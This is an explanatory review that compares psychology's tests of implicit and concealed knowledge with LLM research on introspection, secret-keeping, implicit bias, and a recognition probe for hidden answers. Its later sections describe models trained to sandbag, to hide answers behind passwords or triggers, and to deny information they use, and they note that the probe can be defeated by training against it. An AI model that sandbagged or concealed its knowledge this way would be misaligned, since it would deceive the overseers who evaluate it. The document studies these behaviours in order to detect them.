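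Mutual information measures how much the chosen number reveals about the injected concept. It is 0 bits if the choice reveals nothing and 3.17 bits if it always identifies the concept. The text about introspection raised it from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. With that text, the right concept received an average probability of about 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

Accuracy varied widely between concepts. The model chose "programming" 99.7% of the time when researchers had injected that concept, but also 43% of the time overall. It chose "love" 39% of the time when they had injected it and only 5% of the time overall, which is better evidence of recognition. It almost never identified cats or bread.

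The highest score, 1.66 bits, came from a poetic prompt that asked whether anything was "echoing". The researchers note that yes-or-no detection was at chance where identification was best. On its face, this matches the pattern in blindsight, where forced choices are correct but reports are uninformative.

Lederman and Mahowald object that traces of a concept can persist and influence the choice of number without the model recognising them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. The objection matters more for deciding whether models have self-knowledge than for finding hidden information, since the test still recovers a good deal about a concept that remains only in the stored record.

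Lederman and Mahowald's own experiments suggest that detection is content-agnostic: a model can detect that something has happened without identifying what. They injected 821 concepts into their two large models and counted only coherent replies. Qwen detected 54% of injections at its best layer, but it named at most 14% of the concepts correctly at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial knowledge of the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer.

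The timing of the names also supports this. Qwen usually named a wrong concept about 12 words into its reply, but at some layers it took up to about 43 words to name the right one. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, detection barely changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. The model seems to first detect a disturbance and then guess its content, with the continuing injection gradually drawing it towards the right word. The blindsight patient SL may likewise have noticed something without knowing what it was.

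Some of Qwen's yeses did not reflect detection. In 29% of the trials with an injection at one of the settings that worked well, it also said that it felt as though it had hands. The false-alarm rate of zero comes from only 30 trials, and a true rate of 10% would produce no false alarms in that many trials about 4% of the time.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models that answer "yes" are detecting injections in particular. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which could tell injections from normal trials, often reported an injection on these trials too. When the researchers offered a separate answer for a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. A "yes" may therefore mean only that something is unusual.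 Pearson-Vogel's team reply that a strange prompt also changes a model's activations, so the model may detect a real internal change but mistake its source.

### Where the "no" comes from

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the denial in Gemma 3 27B to internal features called gates. The gates are most active when there is no injection, and they push the reply towards "No". An injection activates many features in earlier layers, which together make the gates less active.

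When the researchers reset the gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to about 10%. They also wrote the opening of the reply themselves, so that it already claimed an injection and the model only had to name the concept. In that test, resetting the gates lowered correct naming only from 58% to 46%. The gates therefore affect whether the model reports an injection much more than whether it can name the concept.

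Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a similar division in three smaller models. Each model saw ten labelled tokens and had to say which one had received an injection, or answer "none". When the researchers injected concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, the models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% by chance. A small group of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, influenced whether the model named any position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which one. When the researchers reset the first group to its state without an injection, the model answered "none" more often, even though the later heads still supplied the location.

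Training a model to refuse requests may also contribute to its denials. When Macar and colleagues removed the component of Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Unlike the effect of Pearson-Vogel's background text, this increase in detection could be due to a looser criterion alone. If the true false-alarm rate was about 0.1% before the removal, d′ was about 1.8 both before and after.

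Later training does more than hide an ability that models already have. After pretraining alone, Gemma claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training, began to distinguish injections from normal trials only after training on pairs of better and worse replies. That stage also reduced its false alarms to about zero. The same kind of training may therefore make a model's "yes" answers informative while leaving it with "no" as its default answer.

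### Recognising its own text

Injections are artificial, but a related disturbance occurs in ordinary use when someone else writes part of a model's reply. Lindsey wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before the answer, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word. Claude's account of its intentions therefore depends partly on earlier activations, and a researcher can make the account false by changing them.

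Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared this explicit report with an implicit sign of recognition. A chatbot is more certain of the next word when it reads its own text than when it reads another model's. They measured this with entropy, which is low when a few words have most of the probability, and found it was three to four times lower when models were generating their own text. Each of five models had lower entropy on its own replies than on those of the other four. A version of Llama 3.1 70B with only pretraining showed no such difference.

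To test the explicit report, the researchers gave Llama an open request, such as to think of a food, and wrote the opening of its reply themselves, for example about haggis. They then asked it whether somebody had written that opening for it. On five topics, Llama gave the correct answer a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced its stored record of the request with the record of a request to describe haggis, so that the opening matched what the user had apparently asked for. The probability of the correct answer fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth.

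They also split the effect of this replacement into two parts. One part lay along the activation directions that represent surprise and uncertainty, which are linked to the implicit sign. Applying this part alone did not change the model's verdict, while applying the rest had the full effect. The two kinds of recognition therefore appear to use different mechanisms, as Bauer proposed for conscious and covert face recognition.

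The two tests in this comparison measure different information, a fault Schmidt also found in some priming studies. Entropy reflects whether the text resembles the model's own writing, whereas the verdict depends on whether the opening fits the request. The results are good evidence for separate mechanisms, but they don't show that a model recognises its own text but cannot say so.

### Using a preference before being able to report it

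A model can also begin to use information long before it can report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had preferences, such as how much a quiet washing machine mattered compared with a cheap one, but the training examples showed only the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute.

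After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its descriptions of those preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never trained on describing its preferences. The earlier version is a clear case of a model using information that it does not report correctly, but it is not a case of denial, because the model gave inaccurate weights rather than answering that it didn't know.

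The researchers then removed the effects of training one layer at a time and found that the later version relied on information about preferences that was five or six layers earlier in the network. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, could not describe its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. A likely explanation is that the information has to arrive early enough for later layers to put it into words. This would be a failure of access, which is also the standard reading of blindsight. It arose without any training to conceal or deny the preferences.

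Atkinson and colleagues also measured how much models used the same components to make choices as to describe their preferences. On a scale where 1 means identical use, models that described their preferences accurately averaged 0.34 and those that described them inaccurately averaged 0.08. Computing this score does not require reading the descriptions, so it would be useful when nobody can check a model's report against its behaviour. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score is only weak evidence that a particular model's report is wrong.

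## Does concealed information show up in tasks that never ask for it?

An indirect test avoids the denial that a direct question can trigger in a model trained to give one. Researchers have adapted several indirect tests from psychology, and the information often affects the model's responses. But few of these studies asked the model whether it had the information, so most show that the information influenced the model, but not that the model denied having it.

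### Priming

*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models for priming. Each model read either a passage on a vivid theme, such as an Arctic expedition, or a dry technical specification. After two unrelated exchanges, it did a small creative task, such as inventing a name or a slogan. A second model compared the results from the two conditions and rated how much of the theme had carried over. The models' average ratings ran from 43 to 52, around the lower end of the scoring guide's "strong" range.

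Such a rating has no chance level, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The passage also stayed in the conversation, where the models could attend to it directly, so they did not need to retain it as an amnesic patient must. Nobody asked the models about the passage, so there was no denial to compare with the priming.

### A secret word in a story

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, used a forced choice instead of a rating. They put a secret word, such as "violin", in a model's prompt and told the model not to mention the word or hint at it. Then they asked for a short story on any subject. A reader model, normally the same model as the writer, received two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Because some reader models tended to pick whichever story came first,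 they presented each pair in both orders.

None of the stories contained the secret word, but readers matched most models' stories to the right words well above chance. The table also shows the results of a stronger instruction to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret.

| Writer | Correct matches when told not to hint | Correct matches when told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
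| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

Some of the stories made the secret word easy to guess. When the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens. In a harder test, the reader had up to 20 guesses at the word, with no options to choose from. The reader named Opus's word in 14 of 30 attempts, but GPT-5.4's in only one.

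The prompts differed only in the secret word, so a consistent match between words and stories means the word affected the writing. A model other than the writer can detect this effect. Opus matched 87% of DeepSeek's stories to the correct word, more than DeepSeek did.

The scores are less precise than they look, however, because each comes from about 420 answers that reuse the same 15 stories. For each word, the reader in effect ranks the 15 stories by how well they fit, and the score is the share of the other 14 that rank below the right one. If the stories contained no information, the right one could land anywhere in the ranking, so the score for a single word could be anything from 0% to 100%. The average over 15 words would then have a standard error of up to about 8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 if the answers were treated as independent. Scores above 70% are still very unlikely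 to be luck, but Grok's 64% is less certain. On two further sets of 15 words, the four highest-scoring models scored between 60% and 78%, which makes the overall finding much more reliable.

### When the traces disappear

Small models showed little or no leakage. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored near chance, while the 70-billion version scored 84%. Gemma 3 scored 59% with 4 billion parameters and 83–84% with 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend better to the prompt and write more varied stories, so a secret can affect which of several good ideas they choose. But if the small models also read their own stories, their low scores may just reflect poor reading. Giving those stories to a large model would show whether this is the case.

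Scores on short jokes were between 46% and 55%, about what guessing would produce, because models tend to tell the same joke whatever the secret word is. Opus told one about scientists not trusting atoms for 11 of the 15 words, so a reader could not tell those words apart. Without a secret, Opus always told a joke about a library. A reader who knew this could have inferred from the atoms joke that the prompt was different, but not which word it contained. The null result therefore applies only to the question the reader had to answer, which was about the word itself.

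Sonnet and DeepSeek leaked about as much concealed information in longer jokes of three or four paragraphs as in stories. Only Llama clearly leaked it in five-paragraph essays, even though the models could choose the topic. An indirect test seems to need a task that leaves the model many choices.

Other content in the prompt can also hide the traces. When Holtzman and West told Llama to focus on a second word instead, readers matched the real secret only 51% of the time but the second word 71%.

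### Writing away from the secret

Under the stronger instruction, the reader's accuracy fell well below 50% for every model except DeepSeek. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed, so a reader looking for the "patience" story will naturally pick the other one. For GPT-5.4, reversing the reader's answers would have made 91% of them correct, so the secret still had a large effect on the stories.

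Told to avoid all associations with its secret word, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those where the secret was "violin" or "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. That story doesn't reveal the secret by itself, but it stands out next to the others.

The same logic applies in the exclusion condition of process dissociation, where people who use unusually few of the listed words also reveal that they know the list. For the models, the baseline is 50%, and a model with no information about the secret could not stay reliably below it. Under the milder instruction, most models failed in the opposite way and brought up the forbidden theme anyway, much as someone trying to avoid the listed words may still think of CHAIR.

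The comparison is limited because the model has its secret word in the prompt throughout, whereas the person has forgotten that CHAIR was on the list. The model's leak therefore shows poor control over the word's influence rather than a failure to access it.

A tester can reverse the reader's answers only if they know that the model is steering its writing away from the secret. Holtzman and West tried telling readers to look for topics that seemed deliberately absent. This raised the score for Opus from 25% to 60% and for Grok from 30% to 70%, but the other models they tested this way stayed below 50%. In open guessing across all seven models, readers named the secret in 45 of 210 attempts under the milder instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one.

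GPT-5.4's score of 42% under the milder instruction is harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 may steer away from the secret even when told only not to hint at it. It also scored below chance with the other two sets of words, at 41% and 33%, so bad luck probably doesn't fully explain the low scores. But Opus scored 43% on the original stories, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few stories, and DeepSeek scored exactly 50%. GPT-5.4's low scores may therefore come from how it reads stories rather than how it writes them.

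The scores for single words are weak evidence. GPT-5.4 was always right about "entropy" and always wrong about "bracket", but with one story per word, luck alone would produce about one perfect score and one zero in every 15 words.

### Keeping a secret is not the same as denying it

Holtzman and West showed that a model can use a word it was told to conceal. They never asked their models whether they had a word, so the study does not show a model using information that it denies having. Cywiński's Gemma copies use information about the user's sex while denying that they have it.

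The tester could add the missing direct question by asking each writer afterwards whether its prompt contained a secret word. Writers without a secret would have to be asked too, to measure false alarms. Even then, the obvious reason for a "no" would be that the prompt orders the model to keep the word hidden. The experiment is more useful as a check on the method. Holtzman and West know the secret, so they can measure how often a story reveals it before anyone applies the test to a model whose secrets are unknown.

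### Stereotypes in word pairs and decisions

The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words with two keys. In one version, words for women and words about family share one key, and words for men and words about careers share the other. Later, the pairings switch. Most people sort faster when the pairings match the stereotype, and this often includes people who say they don't believe it.

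Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted this test for eight models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They first gave GPT-4 standard tests of open bias, and it did well. One test asks which of two unemployed people didn't work hard enough, without giving any evidence. On 98% of such questions, GPT-4 correctly answered that there was not enough information.

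The researchers then gave models a shuffled list of family and career words, such as "wedding" and "salary", and asked them to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of family words that went to Julia plus the share of career words that went to Ben, minus 1. It is 1 if every pair fits the stereotype, 0 if the names make no difference and −1 if every pair reverses it. The average scores across models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

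Bai and colleagues tested whether such associations matter outside word lists by having models write short profiles of two people and then divide two roles between them. When Julia and Ben were to lead workshops on weddings and management, models tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. These decisions also showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word pairs. GPT-4 was even less biased when it judged one person at a time, approving of women studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

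GPT-4's word pairs also predicted its decisions. Each 1-point increase in the pairing score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so it may simply have kept its decisions consistent with the word pairs it had already written. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decisions closely mirrored the word pairs, which limits what the decisions show about realistic uses.

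None of this is a denial of knowledge. GPT-4 rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people, but someone can reject a stereotype and still know that it exists. GPT-4 came closest to a denial when Bai and colleagues asked it to check its own replies for bias and it largely failed to find any. That may only mean that GPT-4 does not count such pairs as bias. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes a clearer contradiction from an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 tended to complete sentences such as "X are nurses as Y are surgeons" with "women" and "men", and then labelled its own completions wrong.

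### Are the pairings only statistics of language?

Models learn from text in which women's names and words about weddings often occur together. In the blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, which draws on a conversation with Ari Holtzman, Jessica (2024) argues that nobody should be surprised to find this correlation in a model. Fine-tuning mostly changes how a model responds to prompts like those it was fine-tuned on, so other prompts will still bring out what it learned before. Removing every unwelcome correlation would also damage useful ones.

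The word-pairing task also exaggerates weak associations. The model has to choose one of the two names, so a slight preference can decide every pair, and after a few pairs it may just continue the pattern. A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean the association is strong.

But knowing where an association came from doesn't tell us whether the model uses it, since models learn facts from the statistics of text too. The objection is a good reason not to call the result a secret prejudice, though it is a weaker reason to doubt that the association affects decisions. The role assignments are better evidence of whether it does than the word pairs are.

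Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, looked at associations that developers have no reason to suppress. "Cause" is a neutral word that often appears near bad things such as damage, while "restore" often appears near good things such as health. When four models rated how pleasant such words are, their ratings did not differ significantly between the two types. But when the models had to pair these words with clearly pleasant and unpleasant ones, they tended to match words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones.

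Treating these results as a dissociation between a direct and an indirect test of the same words would repeat the mistake that the birth weights illustrated. The direct test compared four words of one type with four of the other, whereas the indirect test combined 200 runs. With so few words, only a large difference in the ratings would have been significant, and the difference in Claude's ratings was close to significant (p = 0.069). The models may therefore have reported the same slight associations in their ratings that appeared in their pairings.

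Reasoning before answering changed the social results in some models. The average pairing score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude Opus 4.1, but barely changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The score for words like "cause" did not fall in any model. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in the values that developers train into a model. If so, an indirect test can lose its advantage once the model reasons about what the task is for.

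Lee and Lai found signs that associations can show up in tasks that never ask about them. They had reasoning models sort names either with a stereotype or against it, and counted the tokens each model used to reason as a substitute for reaction time. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the sorting went against the usual association. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern for race and gender, and its reasoning mentioned "IAT", short for Implicit Association Test, in about 16% of trials. A model might also use extra tokens to check an instruction that looks odd, so a higher count doesn't prove an automatic association.

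Refusals complicate the comparison further. Claude refused 21% of the trials, mostly when the sorting followed the stereotype, while o3-mini refused 6%, mostly when the sorting went against the stereotype. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis, which removes different kinds of trial for different models. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) instead uses a forced choice and analyses compliance separately from how the model classifies the words.

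### Patterns that a model follows but cannot describe

People can learn to follow the rules of an invented language without being able to state them. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) repeated three experiments on this kind of learning with GPT-4o and o3-mini, then asked the models what they had noticed.

In one experiment, the models read short passages with nine made-up nouns. In one version, five of the nouns formed their plural with "-ka" and the other four each had a different ending. The models then had to give plurals for new nouns. GPT-4o used "-ka" 42% of the time, but when asked how it had decided, it named "-ka" as the regular ending in none of 15 runs. o3-mini used "-ka" 76% of the time and named it in 10 of 15 runs.

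GPT-4o's result is only weak evidence of knowledge it could not report. It used "-ka" 42% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random among the five endings, which suggests some influence from the passages. But about 76% of the plurals in the passages ended in "-ka", so GPT-4o did not follow the pattern closely. In a second version with only three regular nouns, it used "-ka" just 5% of the time.

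The question "How did you decide?" was also vague, leaving the model to work out what the tester wanted to know. "Which ending was the most common?" would have been more direct. In another experiment, with strings of letters that followed hidden rules, Ma and Xu did ask specific questions, such as which letter usually came first. Both models learned the easier set of rules better and also answered questions about it more accurately, so there was no clear gap between what they had learned and what they could report.

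o3-mini came closest to a denial in the remaining experiment, where it had to judge whether sentences in an invented language were correct. Asked about the patterns it had seen, it replied in one run, "I did not derive a concise or precise set of rules". Yet it could correct almost all the faulty sentences that Ma and Xu showed it afterwards. It was probably comparing sentences with the examples it had been given, which were still in the conversation, rather than applying hidden knowledge of the rules, in which case its denial was true. It referred to these examples when making its corrections, and it had rejected nearly every test sentence, including correct ones that were not among the examples.

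## Can recognition among decoys tell a hidden answer from an erased one?

Few of these indirect tests had a denial to compare with their results. The Concealed Information Test does, because it looks for knowledge that a police suspect denies having. The psychologist David Lykken published the first influential experiments with it in 1959. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted it to find answers that a model knows but doesn't give. The adapted test is good at finding hidden answers, but when it finds nothing, the answer may still be in the model's weights, and a little retraining often brings it back.

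### Testing for recognition rather than lying

Most police polygraph tests use questions such as "Did you do it?" and look for physical signs of lying. But no physical response is specific to lying, as Ben-Shakhar (2012) explains in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*. Innocent suspects also find the question alarming, so their bodies may respond the same way.

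Lykken instead tested whether suspects knew details that only the culprit should know. *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample* (Suchotzki, Kakavand and Gamer, 2019) gives the example of a stolen bag. The examiner asks what colour it was and offers "yellow", "green", "blue", "red" and "black". The suspect may say "no" to all of them. But people respond more strongly to things that are significant to them, so someone who knows the bag was red will tend to sweat slightly more at "red" than at the other colours.

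The test therefore detects recognition, whether or not the suspect lies about it, but it can't show where the knowledge came from. A witness, or someone who had heard about the theft from a friend, would also recognise the colour, so a positive result never establishes guilt.

The test is fair only if an innocent person cannot tell the true detail from the decoys. If a newspaper has reported the colour, or red is the only likely colour for such a bag, a strong response to "red" proves very little. If all five colours seem equally likely, the risk of a false accusation depends only on the number of questions and options. With six questions of five options each, an innocent person has about a 1.7% chance of responding most strongly to the true detail on four or more.

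In Lykken's first experiment, some volunteers committed mock crimes and others did not. He identified 88% of the guilty and wrongly accused none of the innocent. Ben-Shakhar and a colleague later combined 80 laboratory studies and found that people who knew the relevant details scored, on average, 1.55 standard deviations higher than people who didn't (d = 1.55). If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen person from the first group will outscore one from the second about 86% of the time.

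Results from real investigations are weaker. In two studies of Israeli police cases, the test wrongly identified only 2% and 5% of innocent suspects as guilty but missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones. The examiners used only about two questions per case, so a longer test might have missed fewer.

A guilty suspect can also try to beat the test, most effectively by strengthening the response to the decoys, for example by biting one's tongue or recalling an exciting memory. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of mental countermeasures*, had volunteers steal a ring and then measured a brain response that is larger for significant items. The difference in response between the ring and the decoys had an effect size (d) of 1.17. In a second group, volunteers silently thought of their own first or last name at two of the four decoys, and d was only 0.50. Elaad and Zvi (2019), in *Frequent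 Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, review earlier experiments in which these tricks weakened the evidence from sweating but had less effect on breathing. Guilty people who used them still responded more strongly to the true details than uninformed innocent people did.

### The same design inside a model

Dingeto's method, Probe of Internal Recognition, uses multiple-choice questions, with the wrong options as decoys and the model's activations in place of the skin response. The tester records the activations at one chosen layer for the last token of each option. By that token, the model has processed the whole option. In Gemma 2 9B, activations at the last token identified the right answer 85% of the time, compared with 53% at the first.

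The tester then has to find out what a right answer looks like in those activations. This takes a set of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, the tester subtracts the average activations of the wrong options from those of the right one. Averaging these differences over all the questions gives a list of numbers, w, which Dingeto calls the recognition direction:

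w = average of (right option − mean of the wrong options)

For a new question, every option gets a score:

score = activations · w

The dot means multiplying each activation by the matching number in w and adding up the results. The tester treats the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises.

This invented example uses two activations per option instead of thousands. Suppose the right option's activations exceed the wrong options' average by (2, 1) on one known question and by (4, 1) on another. Then w is the average of these differences, (3, 1). The new question is which metal is liquid at room temperature, and the model, instructed to answer wrongly, answers copper.

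| Option | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | (1, 2) | 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 |
| Copper | (1, 4) | 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 7 |
| Mercury | (3, 1) | 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 |
| Zinc | (0, 3) | 3 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 |

Mercury has the highest score, so the tester concludes that the model recognised the right answer.

The result on a single question can't prove that the model recognizes the right answer, because some option always scores highest. Dingeto therefore also scores questions that the model can't answer, and calls the success rate on these the unknown-item baseline. If the right options merely looked different from the wrong ones, for example by being longer, the method would do well on these questions too.

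This control is good but imperfect, because a question whose wording gives away the answer is more likely to count as known. The known questions may therefore contain more such clues than the unknown ones. Dingeto checked for this by trying to pick the right option from the text alone. For a version of Gemma trained to hide answers, this method chose correctly 30% of the time, compared with 82% for the readout.

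### Hidden answers in eight models

Dingeto first told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The readout picked the right option 70–87% of the time, depending on the model. The baseline for unknown items was 28–40%, and chance was 25%.

Models can also learn to sandbag, which means deliberately performing below their ability on a test. One copy of Gemma 2 9B answered correctly only when the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger, the readout still found 85% of the hidden answers. In a second copy, trained to imitate a weaker model, it found 63%. Dingeto also tested two models that other researchers had built. One answered properly only after a password, and the other had undergone circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the activations behind an ability. The readout found 93% of the hidden answers in the first and 90% in the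 second, with a baseline near 30%.

A model's activations can contain a readable answer that the model doesn't use, so Dingeto also changed the activations. On questions the model could answer, he added the recognition direction at the tokens of a wrong option. Gemma then chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% when he added random directions. As another control, he added the direction that makes the model output the option's letter, which had no effect. The recognition direction had a similar effect in a second model, Phi-4, which chose the wrong option 12% of the time.

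This is evidence that Gemma uses the recognition direction when choosing an answer, but the effect is fairly weak, since Gemma chose the altered option only one time in five. Dingeto also did not establish that Gemma needs this direction, and it may have other ways of representing the right answer.

### Concealed or unknown?

Japanese police sometimes use the Concealed Information Test when they don't know the true detail themselves, for example to find a murder weapon. They present a list of possible places and look for the one that draws the strongest response. Ben-Shakhar describes an experiment of this kind in which volunteers planned a mock terrorist attack. The researchers identified 10 of the 12 planners and wrongly accused nobody, but they picked out only 21 of the 36 details.

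Dingeto's detector is for the similar case in which the tester has no answer key. It compares the highest score with the score of the answer that the model gave:

D = highest score − score of the stated answer

In the invented example, D is 10 − 7 = 3. If the scores on an obscure question were 5, 6, 5 and 4, and the model answered with the first option, D would be only 1. A large D suggests that the model recognises one option but gives another as its answer.

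Dingeto tested the detector on questions whose answers a model was hiding and questions whose answers it didn't have. He measured how often a question from the first group had a larger D than one from the second. This measure, the area under the ROC curve, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. He compared the detector with a "black-box" one that uses only the model's output probabilities.

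On the password-locked model, the internal detector scored 0.89, the black-box detector scored 0.85, and the two combined scored 0.93. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a tester who accepts false alarms on 10% of the unknown questions would catch about 56% of the hidden answers with the black-box detector, 68% with the internal one and 79% with both. On the circuit-broken model, the two detectors were about equal, at 0.85 and 0.86, and the combination scored 0.90.

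Looking inside a model helps most when the model gives wrong answers confidently. The password-locked and circuit-broken models gave wrong answers with low confidence, which made them easier to detect from outside. In a separate experiment, Dingeto sorted Gemma's false answers by confidence. As confidence rose, the black-box score fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the internal score stayed near 0.95.

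On Dingeto's own sandbagging model, the internal detector scored only 0.72. Under the same assumptions, a detector with that score would catch about a third of the hidden answers. A tester with an answer key can do much better by pooling many questions, because the readout finds the right option on 85% of them if the model is hiding the answers and on about 30% if it doesn't know them.

### What the method needs

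The method needs a list of possible answers. For ordinary questions, Dingeto built the list from the model's own replies, given both when it answered honestly and when it hid what it knew. On trivia questions, the readout found 74% of a sandbagging model's hidden answers. But a method that used only the text of the answers found 68%, so most of that success could come from the wording. There is no obvious way to make such a list for a long piece of reasoning.

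The detector also needs a version of the model from before anyone trained it to hide or forget answers. This limits its use, because a tester could simply ask an honest earlier version the questions. The tester would then need the detector only to find out whether the later version still has the answers. That is the right question after unlearning, but not for a model that learned to hide its abilities during its main training.

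A tester could perhaps get around this by learning the recognition direction from subjects the model has no reason to hide, then applying it to subjects it might hide. A direction learned from general-knowledge questions also picked the right option 80% of the time on questions about hazardous subjects. Ten known questions were enough to learn a usable direction in Gemma.

The raw scores fail on some models. In Gemma 3, a few activations are so large that they dominate the scores, and the readout was right only 39% of the time. Putting all the activations on the same scale first raised this to 74%. The readout can also fail if a model has been trained against it, so a negative result is informative only for models without such training.

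### A recognition test or a probe with good controls?

Dingeto's title calls the method a lie detector, although neither his test nor Lykken's detects lies. It isn't obviously a recognition test either. A polygraph examiner doesn't have to learn which way the needle should move for each suspect, but Dingeto learns the recognition direction from examples with known answers, which makes his method a probe.

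One version comes closer to Lykken's. For each question, Dingeto subtracted the options' average activation from each option's activation, then looked for the direction in which the remaining differences were largest. This method needs an answer key only to choose among a few candidate directions. It found the right option 81% of the time on general-knowledge questions, almost as often as the version that learns from answers (83%). Correctness therefore seems to be one of the main ways the options differ inside the model, much as significance to the suspect is one of the main influences on the skin response.

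Controls are important because an earlier kind of probe can appear to find a hidden belief by reading the model's output and reversing it. If there are only two options and the model is lying, the truth is the option it didn't choose. A two-option probe scored 98.5% this way, but it fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on false ones. His own method passed the same test, and with four options, knowing which wrong answer the model gave doesn't identify the right one.

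The method may detect something weaker than recognition, because a model might work out the right answer from the options without having learned the fact, as with the dictionary definitions. This matters little in tests for sandbagging, since a model that can work out the answer can also answer correctly. It matters more when a tester wants to know whether a particular fact is still stored.

The method is best described as a probe with unusually good controls. The most important control, the use of decoys, comes from Lykken. The method is also more direct than checking whether a story reveals a secret, because the tester asks the question openly and measures a second response to it, as Bauer did with skin conductance.

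### When the readout finds nothing

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon, without harming the rest. Dingeto tested models trained with one of two unlearning methods. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes the model so that texts on the unwanted subject produce activations pointing in a random direction. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers. The table shows how often the readout found the right option for questions on the unlearned subjects.

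| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, RMU | 85% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RMU | 85% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO | 85% | 38% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 91% | 46% |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 91% | 51% |

For Gemma and Qwen, the unknown-item baseline was 35%, so the readout found little or nothing after unlearning. In Zephyr, the drop was only partial. When Dingeto made Gemma unlearn only cybersecurity, the readout fell to the baseline in that subject, but it also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry.

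Dingeto concludes that the readout separates a model that won't answer from one that can't, but this depends on what "can't" means. He counts an answer as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back, and as erased if none can, even if retraining could restore it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a much stricter definition of erasure. By their definition, a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if its weights would be the same if the right answer had been 1949.

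RMU may fail even the weaker definition. Deeb and Roger cite a study in which people used carefully written prompts to extract supposedly unlearned knowledge from RMU models, although probes of such models' activations found little. By Dingeto's criterion, some of that knowledge was concealed rather than erased, and a silent readout would have missed it.

### Relearning what a model was trained to forget

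Savings, the faster relearning that some patients with prosopagnosia show, can reveal knowledge that a recognition test misses. Applying this to models is difficult because retraining a model on a fact also teaches it that fact. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others. Knowing the year of one historical event doesn't tell you the year of another, so any of the tested facts that return must already have been in the weights.

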